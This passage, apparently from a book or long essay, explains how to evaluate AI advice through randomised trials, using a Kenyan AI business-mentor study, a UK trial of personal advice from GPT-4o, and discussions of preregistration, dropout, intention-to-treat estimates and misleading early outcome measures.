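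A shop can easily lose money on a discount. If a shopkeeper buys an item for 80 shillings and sells it for 100, a 10% discount halves the profit on each sale, so the shop has to sell twice as many to earn the same.

Two conversations in Otis and colleagues' appendix illustrate the difference. A milk seller from the weaker half had lost customers after raising prices and asked for more detail on flexible pricing. The mentor's suggestions included bulk discounts and buy-one-get-one-free offers. The seller later tried other dairy products but couldn't find a reliable supplier, and the yoghurt failed. A fast-food owner from the stronger half objected that unusual dishes would cost more and scare off low-income customers. This owner tried one special meal, reported fair returns, and asked about the risks before changing the whole menu.

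The new explanation is plausible, but the team arrived at it by exploring the text after their planned survey questions on management, technology and innovation had shown no consistent pattern, and they had already drawn a different conclusion from the same trial. The first explanation may still be partly right, because owners who ask about similar topics can face problems of very different difficulty.

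Discounts and advertising can't be bad for every business. In the control group, 55% of stronger owners mentioned them, about the same share as among weaker owners with the mentor. A new trial could test the explanation directly by randomly removing suggestions about discounts and advertising from some weaker owners' conversations.

### Whether ratings could have revealed the split

A rating of the advice alone would probably have missed the split, because both groups received much the same advice. Suppose one of an answer's five suggestions would raise profit by 15%, one would lower it by 10%, and three would do nothing. An expert who knew these effects would rate the answer as slightly helpful, since the average suggestion raises profit by 1%. But one owner may follow the first suggestion and gain 15%, while another follows the second and loses 10%.

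An expert who rated each suggestion separately might have spotted the risk in cutting prices. But to predict the harm, the expert would also have needed to know which owners would choose that suggestion and how thin their margins were.

The owners' ratings didn't show the split either. In the follow-up surveys, they rated the quality and relevance of the business advice they had received in the past month. These ratings did not differ consistently between owners with and without the mentor, nor did the mentor's effect on them differ consistently between stronger and weaker owners. The questions covered advice from all sources, so they are only a rough measure of what owners thought of the AI mentor. Still, a weaker owner who cuts prices and then has a bad month can easily blame the economy because, like the software developers who misjudged their own speed, they can't see how they would have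 done without the help.

### Newer trials and outcomes chosen in advance

A newer paper, *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026), reports an experiment that gave some of 515 fast-growing startups information about how other companies had reorganised their work around AI. Those startups found 44% more uses for AI, especially in product development and strategy. This shows that information can change what companies try, but a new use for AI may or may not raise profit. The startups also weren't receiving business advice from an AI system.

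Several trials closer to the Kenyan one are on a public registry, where researchers record their plans:

- Anderson (2026), in *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda*, describes an AI mentor that helps business owners in Kampala understand their customers. The team will measure business practices and performance in several rounds of surveys.
- *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia* lists sales, profits, number of workers, management quality and use of technology.
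- *AI Training for Micro-Entrepreneurs* offers an AI course to half of the participants and measures revenue and profit six months later. The other half get nothing until then.
- *The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed* (2026) covers a trial in Tanzania that is due to run until the end of December 2026.

Registering outcomes in advance matters because a long follow-up produces many results. If a team measures twenty unrelated outcomes and the AI system affects none of them, the chance that at least one looks significant at the 5% level is 64%. Readers can't judge a single striking result without knowing how many others the team measured.

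Even a registered plan can leave some choice. The Kenyan team registered four versions of their index, and the published paper focuses on two. They set aside the others because these used a logarithm-like scale, which gives owners who report zero income an enormous influence. That is a good reason, but the team gave it after the trial, and a plan with a single main version would have left no such choice.

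### Personal advice two to three weeks later

Personal advice has no outcome measure as obvious as profit is for business advice. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) used well-being in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. Their team, mostly at the UK's AI Security Institute, recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Most spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o. A randomly chosen control group talked to it about hobbies instead.

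Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The figure stayed above 60% even for high-stakes advice. But 59.5% of the control group, who had only chatted about hobbies, also said they had followed advice. The difference of 16 percentage points is therefore a better measure of the influence of personal advice than the 75.6%. People may also misremember what they did, or say what they think the researchers want to hear.

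The team measured well-being by combining ten questionnaires on mood, anxiety, depression, life satisfaction and similar subjects into one score. Participants filled them in before the conversation, straight afterwards and at the follow-up.

| Comparison with the hobby group | Difference in well-being | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the conversation | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| Two to three weeks later | −0.02 | −0.07 to 0.04 |

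Both kinds of conversation made people feel better, but the effect faded within weeks. It was smaller at first for those who had discussed a problem, perhaps because thinking about it was unpleasant, and by the follow-up the groups felt about the same. Personal advice would have seemed worse than small talk if judged only by the first measurement, and a success if judged only by how many people followed it.

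People who said right after the conversation that they intended to follow the advice were more likely to do so. But their ratings of the advice's value didn't help predict whether they followed it once the team accounted for this intention.

This trial can't show whether talking to a chatbot is better than not talking to one, because every group talked to one. Three weeks is also short for career advice. Someone who decided to retrain as a nurse might feel no better by then but still be glad of the decision in five years. Participants had only one conversation each, with a filter that blocked potentially harmful messages.

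Repeated use can change people's impressions too. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Only some of the chatbots had personal details about the user. Repeated exposure affected how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed more than access to those details did. A rating from the first day may therefore differ from one on the fifth, even if the chatbot hasn't changed.

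### People who drop out or ignore the advice

People drop out of long trials, which can bias the result if those who leave differ from those who stay. Suppose an AI mentor puts ten of a hundred shops out of business and has no effect on the rest. If the ten owners stop answering surveys, the trial will show no harm. The Kenyan team told owners to enter zero if all their businesses had closed, so that failed shops still counted.

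Owners also had to complete three surveys before they were randomly assigned. This removed unreliable participants without making the groups unequal, but it means the results apply to fairly persistent people. Of the 640 owners, 634 completed at least one later survey, and the six who didn't were split evenly between the groups. Even if the three missing owners in the AI group had each performed two standard deviations below average, the group's average would have fallen by only 0.02 standard deviations. In the UK trial, about 95% of participants returned, with no sign that any group lost more people than another.

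Akbulut and colleagues excluded anyone who missed a daily session. People who disliked the chatbot may have been more likely to stop, so the remaining participants could have had a more favourable impression of it than ordinary users would.

A different problem arises when people don't use the help they are offered. In the Kenyan trial, 10% of weaker owners and 14% of stronger owners with access to the mentor never sent it a question. Leaving them out could bias the results, because the owners who used the mentor may have been more energetic or more desperate than those who didn't. Comparing all owners according to their random assignment, whether or not they used the mentor, avoids this bias. It measures the effect of offering the help, which is also what a government or company needs to know before paying for it.

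Researchers can then estimate the effect on users, provided that the offer did nothing for people who never took it up:

effect on users = effect of the offer / share who used it.

If offering the mentor lowered weaker owners' revenue by 10% and 90% of them used it, users' revenue would fall by about 11%.

The UK trial shows why comparing people who followed advice with those who didn't can mislead. People who followed the chatbot's personal advice had gained 0.11 more in well-being by the follow-up than those who didn't. In the hobby group, people who said they had followed advice also gained more than those who hadn't, by 0.17, so the first gap alone doesn't show that the personal advice worked. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who are ready to change their lives may be more likely both to take advice and to feel better. Some participants may also have assumed that the researchers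 expected good news.

### When an early sign can replace a late result

Outcomes can take months to appear, so researchers look for an early sign that could replace them. Medicine has long used such signs, sometimes with bad results. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with such heartbeats were more likely to die. In a later randomised trial, more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo.

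A correlation between the early sign and the late outcome is therefore not enough. In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter condition. Applied to AI help, it says that people with the same early sign must have the same chance of success whether or not they used AI:

P(success | early sign, AI) = P(success | early sign, no AI).

An early sign can mislead about a later outcome. Suppose a university randomly assigns 100 psychologists to plan a study with an AI system and 100 to plan one without it. The early sign is whether the study starts within a month, and the later outcome is whether it produces a clear finding within a year.

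| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Studies that start within a month | 40 | 80 |
| Clear findings among these | 24 (60%) | 36 (45%) |
| Studies that start later | 60 | 20 |
| Clear findings among these | 21 (35%) | 4 (20%) |
| Clear findings in total | 45 | 40 |

In both groups, studies that start early are more likely to succeed, and AI doubles the number that start early. Applying the success rates without AI to the AI group gives a prediction of 0.60 × 80 + 0.35 × 20 = 55 clear findings. The actual number is 40, fewer than without AI.

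Being ready to run a study quickly is not a reliable sign of careful planning when a psychologist has used AI. A psychologist who is ready within a month without AI has usually thought the study through. But anyone can get a complete plan from AI in an afternoon, and many then skip the trial run that would have shown, for example, that a vocabulary test was too easy.

Researchers would be tempted to rely on the early sign because it needs a much smaller and shorter trial. A trial with about 20 psychologists in each group would have a good chance of detecting the jump from 40% to 80% in a month. Detecting the fall from 45% to 40% would take a year and about 1,500 psychologists in each group.

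An early sign deserves more trust if earlier trials of similar help measured both the sign and the outcome, and the effect on one predicted the effect on the other. It also deserves more trust if it is a direct cause of the outcome. In the nap study, a trial run in which students' scores are well spread out is a better sign than an early start, because a test that is too easy would produce scores bunched near the top. Even a good sign can stop working when a new model changes how people plan, so researchers should keep following a random sample of projects to the end. The simulated hindsight that Liang and colleagues used to train chatbots needs the same check, because its value depends on how accurate its predictions are.

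Two months of profit are themselves an early sign of how a business will do over several years. A discount that loses money in October might win customers who stay for years. A fashionable new product might sell well for only a few weeks. Otis and colleagues accept that longer-term effects could differ. For example, owners who learn that the mentor's advice isn't helping may eventually change direction or close the business.

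### Follow-up of research plans

None of these trials followed researchers. The Stanford study of research ideas comes closest, but it had no group of researchers who planned their own work with or without AI, and it ended when reviewers scored the finished projects.

A longer trial could adapt the Kenyan team's rule about closed businesses and count an abandoned study as one without a clear finding. Otherwise, a group that gave up on most of its studies could look successful because of the few it finished. The trial would also have to record how researchers used the time saved, because abandoning a weak study in the second week may be the best result AI advice could have.
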